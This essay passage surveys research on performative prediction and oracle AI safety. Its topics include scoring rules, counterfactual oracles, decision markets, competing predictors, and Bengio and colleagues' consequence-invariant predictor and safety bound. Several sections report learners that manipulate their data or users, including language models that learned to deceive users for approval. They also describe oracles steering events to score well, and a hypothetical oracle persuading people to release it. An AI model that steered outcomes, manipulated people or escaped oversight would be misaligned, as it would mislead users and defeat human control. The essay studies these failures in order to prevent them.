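The first factor, the slope of the reaction function, measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. G′ measures how much an honest forecaster's score would change if the event became slightly more likely, which is the reward for steering. G″ measures how sharply the rule penalizes a misreport. The Brier score has G′(p) = 2p − 1 and G″(p) = 2, so the bound is the slope times the distance between p and 0.5. For the strike forecast, this is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, exactly the error in the table. Dividing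 this bound by one minus the slope gives a bound on the distance from the fixed point, 0.067/0.8 = 0.083, which also exactly equals the actual distance.

By the formula, errors are largest when people respond strongly and the event is already likely or unlikely, because lowering a probability of 0.1 reduces uncertainty more than lowering one of 0.45 by the same amount. The error also depends somewhat on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the best-scoring strike forecast is about 0.194 and the true chance is then 0.239, so the error is 4.5 points instead of 6.7. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event certain if it then doesn't happen. Oesterheld and colleagues found that under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was often certain or nearly certain, as in the bank run.

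They then simulated events with five possible outcomes and a randomly chosen linear reaction. In the 948 runs that finished, the average error was 0.10, and half of the errors were above 0.076. Error here is the straight-line distance between two lists of five probabilities, so an error of 0.10 could mean overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. Errors this large could easily change a decision, but real publics may respond less than the simulated ones.

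### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a suitable rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly people respond. The bound on the error shrinks when G′ is small compared with G″ everywhere, as it is for an exponential function. With G(p) = e<sup>20p</sup>, the ratio is always 1/20, so the error in the strike forecast falls to 0.2/20, or one percentage point. The oracle announces 0.2625, and the true chance is 0.2525.

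This oracle now overstates the risk because the new rule rewards it more when strikes are more likely. The repair makes the forecast nearly honest but leaves the oracle with a stake in what happens, which would matter if several honest answers were available.

The rule would also be hard to use because it penalizes a given error about 22,000 times as heavily near 0.75 as near 0.25. An oracle trained with it would make much less careful forecasts at the lower end. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule guaranteeing a small error has this imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

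Most questions that people would put to an oracle have more than two possible answers, and for these no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. A forecast of three outcomes can be wrong in one direction while people's response moves the probabilities in another, whereas a forecast of two can only be too high or too low. For example, an oracle could misstate how the risk divides between a short strike and a long one if this made a strike less likely. Some rule might still punish that particular lie enough to keep the error small.

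A different approach is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose penalising only the first part of the Brier penalty, the error. Nobody can see the true chance of an event, but it is possible to estimate the error if the same forecast leads to several outcomes. If the event happens in a share r of n cases, the estimate is

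(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for chance variation in r. The average penalty would be zero for an honest strike forecast of 0.25 and 0.0044 for the misleading forecast of 0.167, so the oracle would no longer gain by giving the misleading forecast. The estimate is correct on average with as few as two cases.

This works only for events that repeat under the same conditions, so it can't score a forecast of a single war or financial crisis. Even with many strikes, the scorer has to decide which ones count as repeats. If the scorer pools ports where workers are calm with ports where they are angry, an oracle could announce the average risk everywhere and get a perfect score, like Perdomo's calibrated forecaster who announced 50% every time. The ordinary Brier score rewards an oracle for telling the ports apart, because each forecast then concerns a more predictable event.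 It is difficult to keep that reward while removing the reward for making strikes themselves more predictable.

### Learners that changed their own data

The theorems describe an oracle that already seeks the best score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether ordinary training produces learners that improve their scores by changing their data.

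In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the most accurate prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would always be zero in the next round. The program could therefore make the next round easier to predict by accepting a larger error in the current one.

Programs that learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model a little after each error, almost never learned to make their task easier. This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, even though the formula for scoring predictions stayed the same. Population-based training runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to make the task easier scored better later on, so they multiplied.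 The problem was worse with larger populations and more frequent replacements.

A second test used a game in which a program could cooperate, giving up some reward in the current round to get a larger one in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience and involves no competition between copies. In three of five runs, the program went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. A program that had just cooperated was likely to do so again, so its records linked cooperation with the high rewards that its previous choice had earned.

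The last test simulated a news service that predicted which articles people would click. Showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Above 60% accuracy, programs from population-based training had changed their readers more than equally accurate programs trained the ordinary way.

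Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the two simple tests, with exceptions in small populations, but did not work well for the news service. These programs were tiny, and their designers had deliberately made influence possible. The tests show that the training method can determine whether a learner exploits its influence, but they don't show how often this happens in real systems.

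In Hudson's 2024 experiment, small neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. Their training directly rewarded steering, because it took account of how each prediction affected the decision. The networks learned to steer the choice towards actions with predictable results, so they became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight. The decision maker's gains soon levelled off.

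Later evidence on language models is less direct. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users took the harmful action. In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to identify them while behaving properly with the rest.

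These models learned to change what people did to earn a better rating later, which is close to what an accuracy-seeking oracle might do. But Williams and colleagues rewarded the models for approval, not accurate forecasts, and they describe the setting with harmful actions as unrealistic. Their results make it plausible that a language model could learn to steer people to improve its forecasting score, but the experiments did not test whether one would.

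### Which kinds of training reward steering

One objection is that developers mostly train predictors on old records. No prediction can change outcomes that have already happened, so the most accurate forecast earns the best score. This is true of what the training rewards, and it also holds for some training on new outcomes, as the strike forecast shows.

| Training method | Forecast it leads to |
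|---|---|
| Fit the model to strikes from before the oracle existed | The strike rate in those records |
| Publish forecasts and correct each one by gradient descent on the outcome | 0.25 |
| Publish varied forecasts and reinforce those that score well | 0.167 |
| Release several versions and keep the one with the best record | Whichever is closest to 0.167 |

The second and third methods use the same forecasts, outcomes and scores. After a strike, gradient descent calculates how the penalty would have changed if the forecast had been different but the strike had still happened. On average, this pushes the forecast towards f(p), and the push disappears only at 0.25. Reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and compares the scores they received, which already include any effect on the workers, so it favours 0.167. Oesterheld and colleagues draw the same distinction, and warn that a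 search for the best training settings could reintroduce the incentive if it ranked candidates by their total score in use.

The fourth method favours steering more strongly when the forecasts have more influence. The honest strike forecast and the best-scoring one differ by 0.0042 in average penalty, and developers would need about 29,000 forecasts from each version before that gap was twice its standard error. For the bank run, the gap between an honest 0.1 and a claim of certainty is 0.036, and about 335 forecasts from each version would be enough, if there were that many similar banks. Over a short record, luck would usually matter more than a little steering, but a version with a large influence could soon stand out. The developers wouldn't have to intend this. Customers who kept switching to the forecasting service with the best record would create the same pressure.

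Forecasting systems built on language models can search the web for evidence, which gives developers good reason to use live results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, holds that the most autonomous systems need live tests because they might otherwise find the answers online. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses real-world outcomes as the reward for reinforcement learning. This doesn't reward steering events if nobody acts on the forecasts before the outcome is known, but it would once the forecasts had a large audience.

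Training on old records removes the reward for steering, but the system may still steer once people start to rely on it. Hudson lists this among the ways a predictor could come to steer without being deliberately rewarded for it. A system could do well on old records by announcing what it expects to happen, or by searching for whichever announcement will earn the best score. Under a proper scoring rule, the two methods give identical answers for every event the forecast can't affect, including every event in the training data. Their answers differ only once people react to the forecast, when the first system would look for a forecast that stays true and the second would announce 0.167. There is some reason to expect the first method, because it is simpler and doesn't require working out the effects of each possible answer, but a perfect score on old records is equally good evidence for both.

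## Can the question be put so that the answer's influence drops out?

An oracle can gain by steering only if its answer affects the event that determines its score. Researchers have tried to break this link by changing the question. The oracle could predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, or what would result from each decision its user might make.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

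Armstrong and O'Rorke called their 2017 design a "counterfactual oracle". Each time the oracle answers a question, a random device determines whether the answer is erased. Usually it isn't, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally the answer is erased and nobody ever sees it, but an automated system keeps a hidden record, waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

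In symbols,

reward = I × S(o, F),

where I is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle earns most by announcing the value it expects F to have when the device erases the answer. No choice of o can change that value, because o never reaches anyone.

Suppose the radio station from the bridge example erases one forecast in 20. On those evenings the chance of a jam is 0.9 whatever the forecast was, so the oracle's average Brier penalty per question is

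1/20 × [(p − 0.9)² + 0.09].

Because nobody hears the forecast, the uncertainty term stays at 0.09 whatever the oracle forecasts, so the honest forecast of 0.9 scores best. Making erasures rarer shrinks the penalty for every forecast by the same proportion, so 0.9 still scores best.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models the design as two worlds, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the world without readers, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the one with readers.

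Armstrong and O'Rorke deliberately modeled a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some message would get people to release it. Even this oracle would earn nothing by sending the message, because its reward is already fixed at zero when people read the message. The argument assumes that the oracle's only goal is its reward for the current question and that it can't tamper with the automated scorer. An oracle that had picked up some other goal in training could still pursue it through the answers people read.

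### What the erasures cost

The oracle learns only from erased answers. With one erasure every 20 Fridays, the station would need about three and a half years to collect nine scored forecasts, and a jam rate based on nine evenings would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave the station without a forecast more often.

The erased cases also have to be real tests. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if, after an erasure, doctors test the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer, even when that answer would have warned them against it.

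*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the world model the oracle uses for planning. Users then receive every answer, but the answers are only as good as the oracle's model of how people behave without seeing them.

A real erasure has a different weakness. It removes one answer but leaves the oracle's wider influence in place. Drivers who have heard forecasts for years may treat a Friday without one as if last week's forecast still applied. In the tax-credit example, firms would still expect a credit if one year's advice were erased, so the results wouldn't show how they would invest if the ministry had never consulted an oracle.

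The design also fails if someone asks again after an answer is erased. Suppose the station replaces each erased forecast by broadcasting one from a second copy of the oracle. Drivers now hear a forecast on the evenings that determine the first copy's score. If the second copy announces 0.9, the chance of a jam falls to 0.45, and the first copy scores best by predicting 0.45. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore ruled out asking another oracle the same question after an erasure.

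If both copies always give the same answer, the incentive to steer can return. A program that announces p is then scored on evenings when drivers heard p, so forecasts that make the event more predictable have an advantage again. In the bank-run example, training that kept the best-scoring program would again favour one that announces that a run is certain. If several newspapers used copies of one oracle, erasing the forecast at one of them would also achieve little, because its readers could find the same figure in the others.

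### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the public read a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

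Anyone who has read the answer to a counterfactual question knows that its premise, "nobody reads the answer", is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a world they are not in. Heitzig regards this as a basic fault in counterfactual questions. He says that Bengio and others have recommended such questions, including Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) in *The Scientist AI*.

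One reply is that people often want to know about a future they intend to avoid. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating predictions. For example, no forecast the bridge engineer receives can come true, but she still needs to know that the chance of a jam is 0.8 if she leaves the extra lane closed. Woodford's central bank likewise needed to know what inflation would be if the bank did nothing.

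A driver choosing a route is in a different position. She can't change the traffic by herself, and thousands of other drivers have heard the same broadcast, so a forecast of 0.9 would mislead her and 0.6 would not. The unread forecast suits someone deciding how to prevent the event, but Heitzig's objection is right for someone who has to live with how everyone else responds. A finance minister reading a recession forecast that banks will also read is in both positions and would want both figures. The difference between them would show how much the forecast itself changes the risk of a recession.

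Even designs that do not give the unread forecast as their answer use it for comparison. Heitzig's own proposal reports a range of probabilities, and under certain conditions one end of that range is the probability if no answer is given. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the system withholds an answer if its guardrail predicts that releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Suppose a bank run has a 10% chance if no forecast is published and a 20% chance if a forecast of 20% is published. That forecast is accurate, but publishing it multiplies the odds of a run by 2.25, an increase the system can detect only by comparing the forecast with the 10% chance.

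The engineer can't tell from the unread forecast whether her extra lane would help, because the forecast would be 0.8 whether opening the lane cut the chance of a jam to 0.2 or only to 0.7.

### One forecast for each decision

The engineer could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the lane open and one with it closed. If the oracle affects traffic only through her decision, its influence drops out of each forecast, because traffic with the lane open doesn't depend on which figure persuaded her to open it. The method doesn't help the radio station, which reaches drivers directly. It helps central banks only partly, because shoppers and firms also read their conditional forecasts.

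The options also have to be specific. Hudson imagines a professor who asks which restaurant to visit without specifying a dish. If the forecast is that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, the professor might order something cheap there, which could make the forecast come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant removes this influence but produces a very long list. Hudson proves that the professor could search the list by repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing the halves, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

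A more serious problem is that the user sees the result of only one option. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how this affects the oracle's incentives. Suppose option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. The user always takes the option with the higher forecast, and the oracle is scored only on its forecast for that option.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | User's choice | Chance of success | Expected Brier penalty |
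|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 10% | 0.09 |

Understating A cuts the oracle's penalty by almost two thirds and the user's chance of success by four fifths. The user couldn't detect the lie from the record, because they never try A, and B succeeds exactly as often as the oracle forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem if the user always takes the option that looks best. A rule is symmetric if it doesn't treat any outcome as better than another.

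Decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, have the same flaw. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the market cancels bets on the options the decision maker rejects. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts solar's chance of profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. The last trader knows that solar's real chance is only 1/3.

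If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because the market cancels the solar bets. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the market pays her for the correction. She can profit from what she knows only if the company chooses solar, so she steers it into the worse investment.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by giving every option some chance of being chosen, then dividing the score by the chance of the option the user chose. If the user takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, the score is divided by 0.9 when the user takes the better-looking option and by 0.1 when the user takes the other.

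| Forecast for A | Expected penalty, not reweighted | Expected penalty, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.234 | 0.34 |
| 0.05 (false) | 0.126 | 0.54 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, since the false forecast still gets the lower penalty in the middle column. Dividing the penalty by the chance that the user takes the option fixes this. An option with a 10% chance then counts ten times as much when the user takes it, so on average each option counts as much as if the user had tried both. Chen and colleagues compare the user to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions count for proportionally more.

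They also proved that a decision market gives experts a reason to forecast every option accurately only if each option has some chance of being chosen. An expert gains nothing by accurately forecasting an option the user will never take, because no result can show that a false forecast was wrong.

In the example, random choice lowers the user's chance of success from 50% to 46%. The loss is much larger if one of the options is a disaster. The user can give that option a very small chance, but a user who makes one decision a day and gives it a chance of one in a thousand will still try it about once every three years. That single result would then be weighted by a factor of a thousand. As Hudson points out, people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and they may not know the exact probabilities of their choices.

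The method suits small, frequent choices better. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same weighting to programs that learn from repeated decisions. Chen and colleagues note that experts need only believe that the user will choose and score this way. A capable oracle might not believe that a government would do so when deciding whether to go to war.

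### Paying with a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a user who always follows the expert's recommendation and doesn't want to choose at random. They propose giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the user offers 100 shares at prices that start at one cent and rise by one cent per share to $1.

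If the expert recommends A, each share is worth 50 cents to him on average, so he buys the first 50 and expects a profit of $12.25. If he recommends B, he buys only ten and expects a profit of 45 cents. So he recommends A, and the number of shares he buys reveals A's chance of success.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a scoring rule never discourages the expert from giving the best recommendation, the recommendation's expected payoff is the only fact about its results that the rule can strictly reward him for reporting truthfully. Rewarding him for predicting anything else, such as the chance of one particular outcome, would make him favour options with predictable results. A user who also wants to know how likely the worst case is must find out some other way. With several experts, the user must also stop them from betting against the project, because those who did could profit from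 its failure.

An oracle rewarded with shares would no longer be goal-free, because it would by design have a stake in the project's success. This might be acceptable if the user could write down exactly what counts as success, but Hudson notes that this is difficult in general. The outcome might also change what the user wants, or whether they can report the result honestly. An oracle with a share in its user's reported satisfaction could gain by influencing the report.

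### Making two predictors compete

Hudson's own method, joint scoring, keeps the score about accuracy but makes it relative. Two predictors forecast every option, and each one's score is

its accuracy on the chosen option − the other's accuracy on the chosen option.

The two predictors' scores always add up to zero, so steering the user towards B no longer helps. B is easier for both to predict, and the advantage cancels out.

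The user also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, the user believes the more favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both predictors correctly estimate that A succeeds half the time. If one reports 0.05 and the other reports 0.5, the user chooses A, and the first predictor's score is worse by 0.45², or about 0.20. If both report 0.05, the user chooses B and both score zero, but either one could gain 0.20 by reporting 0.5 instead.

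Hudson proves that when neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the user takes the best option and both predictors forecast it honestly. Their forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong. A user who wants those to be accurate too can choose at random among the acceptable options, without risking a disastrous one. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule works, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

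In Hudson's 2024 experiment, networks trained alone learned to steer the decision maker. Networks did not learn to do this when they competed against a frozen copy of themselves, or against a slightly different version of their own forecasts, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the network. Both kinds of competition improved accuracy across all eight actions, and the decision maker's gains kept rising instead of levelling off.

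Hudson then retrained networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the decision. Competition with an identical copy did about as well as the simpler training, because both methods adjust the network in almost the same way.

These were small networks in an artificial world, and the two competitors were versions of the same network with nearly the same knowledge. Hudson's theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. If they don't, steering the user's choice can improve a predictor's score. Suppose B succeeds 45% of the time, but one predictor wrongly puts it at 5%. Its better-informed rival can report 0.51 for B, just above the 0.5 that both report for A, so that the user chooses B. The rival then wins by about 0.16, because 0.51 is much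 closer than 0.05 to the true 0.45. If it had reported B honestly, the user would have chosen A and the rival would have won nothing.

Competition also doesn't penalize a false report that both predictors make. If training had left both with a preference for B, they could report 0.05 for A every time and both score zero, as two honest predictors would. Each would have to pass up the 0.20 it could gain by exposing the other, so a weak preference might not be enough. But two copies of the same network are likely to share any preference.

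Random decisions and zero-sum scores place different demands on the user, although *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats them and some other remedies as interchangeable parts of a scoring system. Random choice works with a single predictor but sometimes requires the user to make a bad decision. Zero-sum competition avoids this, but it depends on having two equally well-informed predictors that don't share a goal.

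### What a decision causes and what usually accompanies it

Even an honest forecast for each decision can be useless if it answers a slightly different question. In the readmission example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital might ask how likely a patient is to return if staff make a follow-up call and if they don't. Suppose half the patients are frail, and the true chances of readmission are as follows.

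| Patients | With a call | Without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 30% | 40% |
| Others | 8% | 10% |

A call helps every patient. But if staff have always called only the frail patients, then in the records 30% of patients are readmitted after a call and only 10% without one. An oracle that forecasts what usually happens will report those two figures. If the hospital took them as the effects of calling, it would stop calling, and readmissions among frail patients would rise from 30% to 40%.

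Statisticians write the figure in the records as P(return | call) and the figure the hospital needs as P(return | do(call)). The "do" means that someone makes the call regardless of the usual reasons for it. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because staff called every frail patient in them, leaving none for comparison.

Scoring the forecasts against new results doesn't necessarily fix this either. If staff still decide whom to call partly by how frail a patient looks, and the oracle can't see this, then 30% remains the best-scoring forecast for a call, however many predictors compete. Hudson's theorems avoid the problem because the user in them decides from the forecasts alone. In practice, the hospital can solve it by choosing at random. If it tossed a coin to decide whether to call some patients, and scored only the forecasts for those patients, frail patients would be equally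 common in both groups, and the best-scoring forecasts would be 19% with a call and 25% without one.

An oracle can make the same mistake about its own answers. The radio station tends to announce high figures on rainy Fridays, so in its records a high forecast is a sign of rain. Heitzig notes that an oracle that models where its reports come from should treat a possible report as an intervention, not as evidence. It should predict what drivers would do if the station announced 0.2 tonight, whatever the weather. Otherwise it might predict that announcing a low figure would make rain less likely.

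## Can training leave a predictor with no stake in outcomes?

Some people, such as drivers choosing a route, want a public forecast that comes true, rather than one that nobody reads or a separate one for each decision. For that, they need a predictor that gains nothing from the forecast's effects, and developers can try to produce one by changing how the predictor learns.

### Treating the outcome as given

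The simplest method is to treat the outcome as given, as gradient descent did in the dockworkers' example. When the oracle raises its forecast p slightly, its expected Brier penalty changes at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′ is the slope of the reaction function. The first term comes from the error in the forecast. The second exists only because the forecast affects the event, and it is the part that rewards steering. For the strike, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, the first term is zero at the honest forecast of 0.25, but the second is 0.1. An oracle trained on the whole expression would therefore lower its forecast until it reached 0.167.

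A "stop-gradient" removes the second term. This standard instruction in machine-learning software makes a program treat some quantity as a constant while it calculates an update. If the program treats the outcome as a constant, only 2(p − f(p)) remains. That is zero only at a fixed point, where p = f(p), so training can settle only there.

Treutlein and Hudson describe the result as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part picks the forecast p that scores best against the oracle's current belief q, and the other adjusts q to match f(p). The game is in equilibrium, with neither part able to do better by changing its own number, only when p = q = f(p), which for the strike is 0.25. If the forecasting part moved first and took into account how the belief would respond, it would pick 0.167.

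If there are several fixed points, the one the oracle finds still depends on where training starts. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a model may learn a different objective from the one its training rewarded, and pursue it when given new questions.

Dividing influence among many forecasters has a similar effect. Suppose a newspaper publishes the average of 100 forecasts of the strike and scores each forecaster separately. Each forecaster can move the published figure only a hundredth as far, so the best-scoring forecast misses the true chance by about 0.05 percentage points instead of 6.7. But this works only if the forecasters choose their forecasts independently. A hundred copies of one network would all change together, so training that rewarded them for their total score would restore the full incentive.

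### Learning from a fixed set of records

Stop-gradient training can still use live outcomes. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the Canadian research organisation LawZero, proposed a predictor that instead learns only from records collected before its training begins. They hope it will never develop preferences about the future.

The form of the records matters because people write most text for some purpose, such as selling or persuading. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset would record that the company made this statement on a certain date, which leaves open whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven results would appear as plain facts.

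Suppose the predictor initially gives the product a 50% chance of being safe. Companies call their products safe 95% of the time when they are and 80% of the time when they aren't. After reading the statement, the predictor should raise its estimate to

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

If the dataset had instead recorded "the product is safe" as a fact, the estimate would have jumped to 100%.

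Recording claims this way should also make the predictor less likely to adopt the aims of the people who wrote the text. A language model learns to continue human writing, including passages in which people deceive others or protect themselves. LawZero's predictor would have to explain why people wrote such things, and it would always have to consider truth as one possible explanation for a claim. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what converting text into records must achieve, but not a complete method for doing it.

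The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and the evidence. The starting beliefs, or prior, P<sub>0</sub>, give some probability to every causal model of the world that the system can express, favouring those with short descriptions. If D<sub>n</sub> is the dataset, the right answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is

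P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>).

For a given prior and dataset, the posterior probability does not depend on who reads the answer or what they do next. Training uses a loss that is zero only when all the predictor's answers equal the posterior. Changing an answer from the posterior to influence someone therefore always increases the loss, though the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

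### Removing rewards for consequences

Developers could give a predictor a good target but still choose between predictors on other grounds, so Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training. The loss, the update rule and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not favour any predictor because of what its answers cause or are expected to cause, whether good or bad. For example, developers may not keep the version with the smallest error after release.

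They also give a mathematical version of the requirement, based on symmetry. Suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one each day. The chance that it moves up is whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor that preferred the number 5 could announce a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number was below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. The number would then drift towards 5.

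Before release, the future in which the number goes up is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which it goes down, so a predictor with no preference between them should give mirrored answers. For example, if it announces a 75% chance of a rise at 3, it should announce a 75% chance of a fall at −3. The predictor that prefers 5 fails this test because it announces a likely rise at both. Bengio and colleagues proved that the posterior passes every test of this kind, and they require training to treat each predictor and its mirror image alike.

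They acknowledge that a predictor that steered the number towards zero would pass the test, because zero is its own mirror image. More generally, the symmetry protects only against preferences between futures that the prior treats alike, and it protects more when an outcome has many equally likely alternatives that a question can describe. They leave open how often real events have such alternatives. A bank's survival and its failure, for instance, are rarely equally likely.

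### Forecasting the effects of its own answer

A predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention, so it can estimate the chance of a strike if someone releases a forecast of 0.167 (the correct estimate is 0.233). The loss depends only on whether this estimate matches the posterior, so it is the same whether someone then releases 0.167, 0.25 or nothing.

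The scaffold, the ordinary program around the predictor, can then look for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(strike | do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. For the strike, it finds 0.25. When several forecasts satisfy the equation, the scaffold has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping beliefs and consequences apart in training by splitting the loss into two parts. One part fits explanations to the old records. The other trains forecasts to follow from those explanations, with a stop-gradient that prevents it from changing the explanations. The predictor then can't come to favour a theory of the past because of what it implies about the future. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this satisfies the symmetry requirement.

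The predictor would still need evidence about how people react to its answers. The proposal is to create small, artificial situations in which a forecast affects an outcome and add the results to the dataset. These might teach the predictor that announcing a forecast can change the outcome, but they can't show how far a whole country would trust an oracle. The design also assumes that the same causal mechanisms produce past and future events. Economists made a similar assumption about deep parameters, and it sometimes failed. That failure would make the predictor less accurate, but wouldn't by itself give it a preference among outcomes.

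### The safety bound

No real training run will reach the posterior exactly, so the predictor will make errors, and these might combine to cause serious harm. To rule this out, the designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with a guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit compared with never answering. The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior.

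Bengio and colleagues then prove that at every step of training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

To define these factors, sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training loss.

- R<sub>shell</sub> measures how rare dangerous predictors are before training. It is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random.
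- C<sub>bad</sub> measures how much training favours dangerous predictors. It is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C<sub>bad</sub> = 1,000, then the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound holds in each band after training, so it also holds for the average over all bands. If C<sub>bad</sub> were a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

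The argument for a small R<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. For example, a predictor might check a mental-health chatbot's replies before users see them. To harm 100 healthy users badly, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10<sup>20,000</sup> would make them all.

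That figure depends almost entirely on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume and neural networks rarely have. A single wrong belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could lead a predictor to approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors held that belief, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, and that their estimate of rarity could fail if the loss hardly penalises harmful errors. They expect such misunderstandings to conflict with other evidence and so raise the loss. That is plausible for a belief about flattery, since there is plenty of evidence about its effects, but less plausible for a belief about a danger that has never occurred.

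C<sub>bad</sub> may be small because training has no signal that points towards danger. A dangerous predictor makes a rare set of coordinated errors, and the loss doesn't measure how close a predictor is to making them. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared a feature it responds to, such as the size of their gradients. Researchers could look for this by testing whether such features predict danger among predictors with similar losses.

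In practice, no one can calculate either factor directly. A search could show that R<sub>shell</sub> is large if it found many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small. Random starting values nearly always give a bad predictor, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would be.

| Part of the argument | Its status |
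|---|---|
| The posterior has no preference between futures that the prior treats alike | Theorem |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub> | Theorem, if a finite C<sub>bad</sub> exists |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | Informal argument |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Informal argument |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep total risk within the limit | Assumption, to check for each use |
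| Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to produce a harmful result | Assumption |

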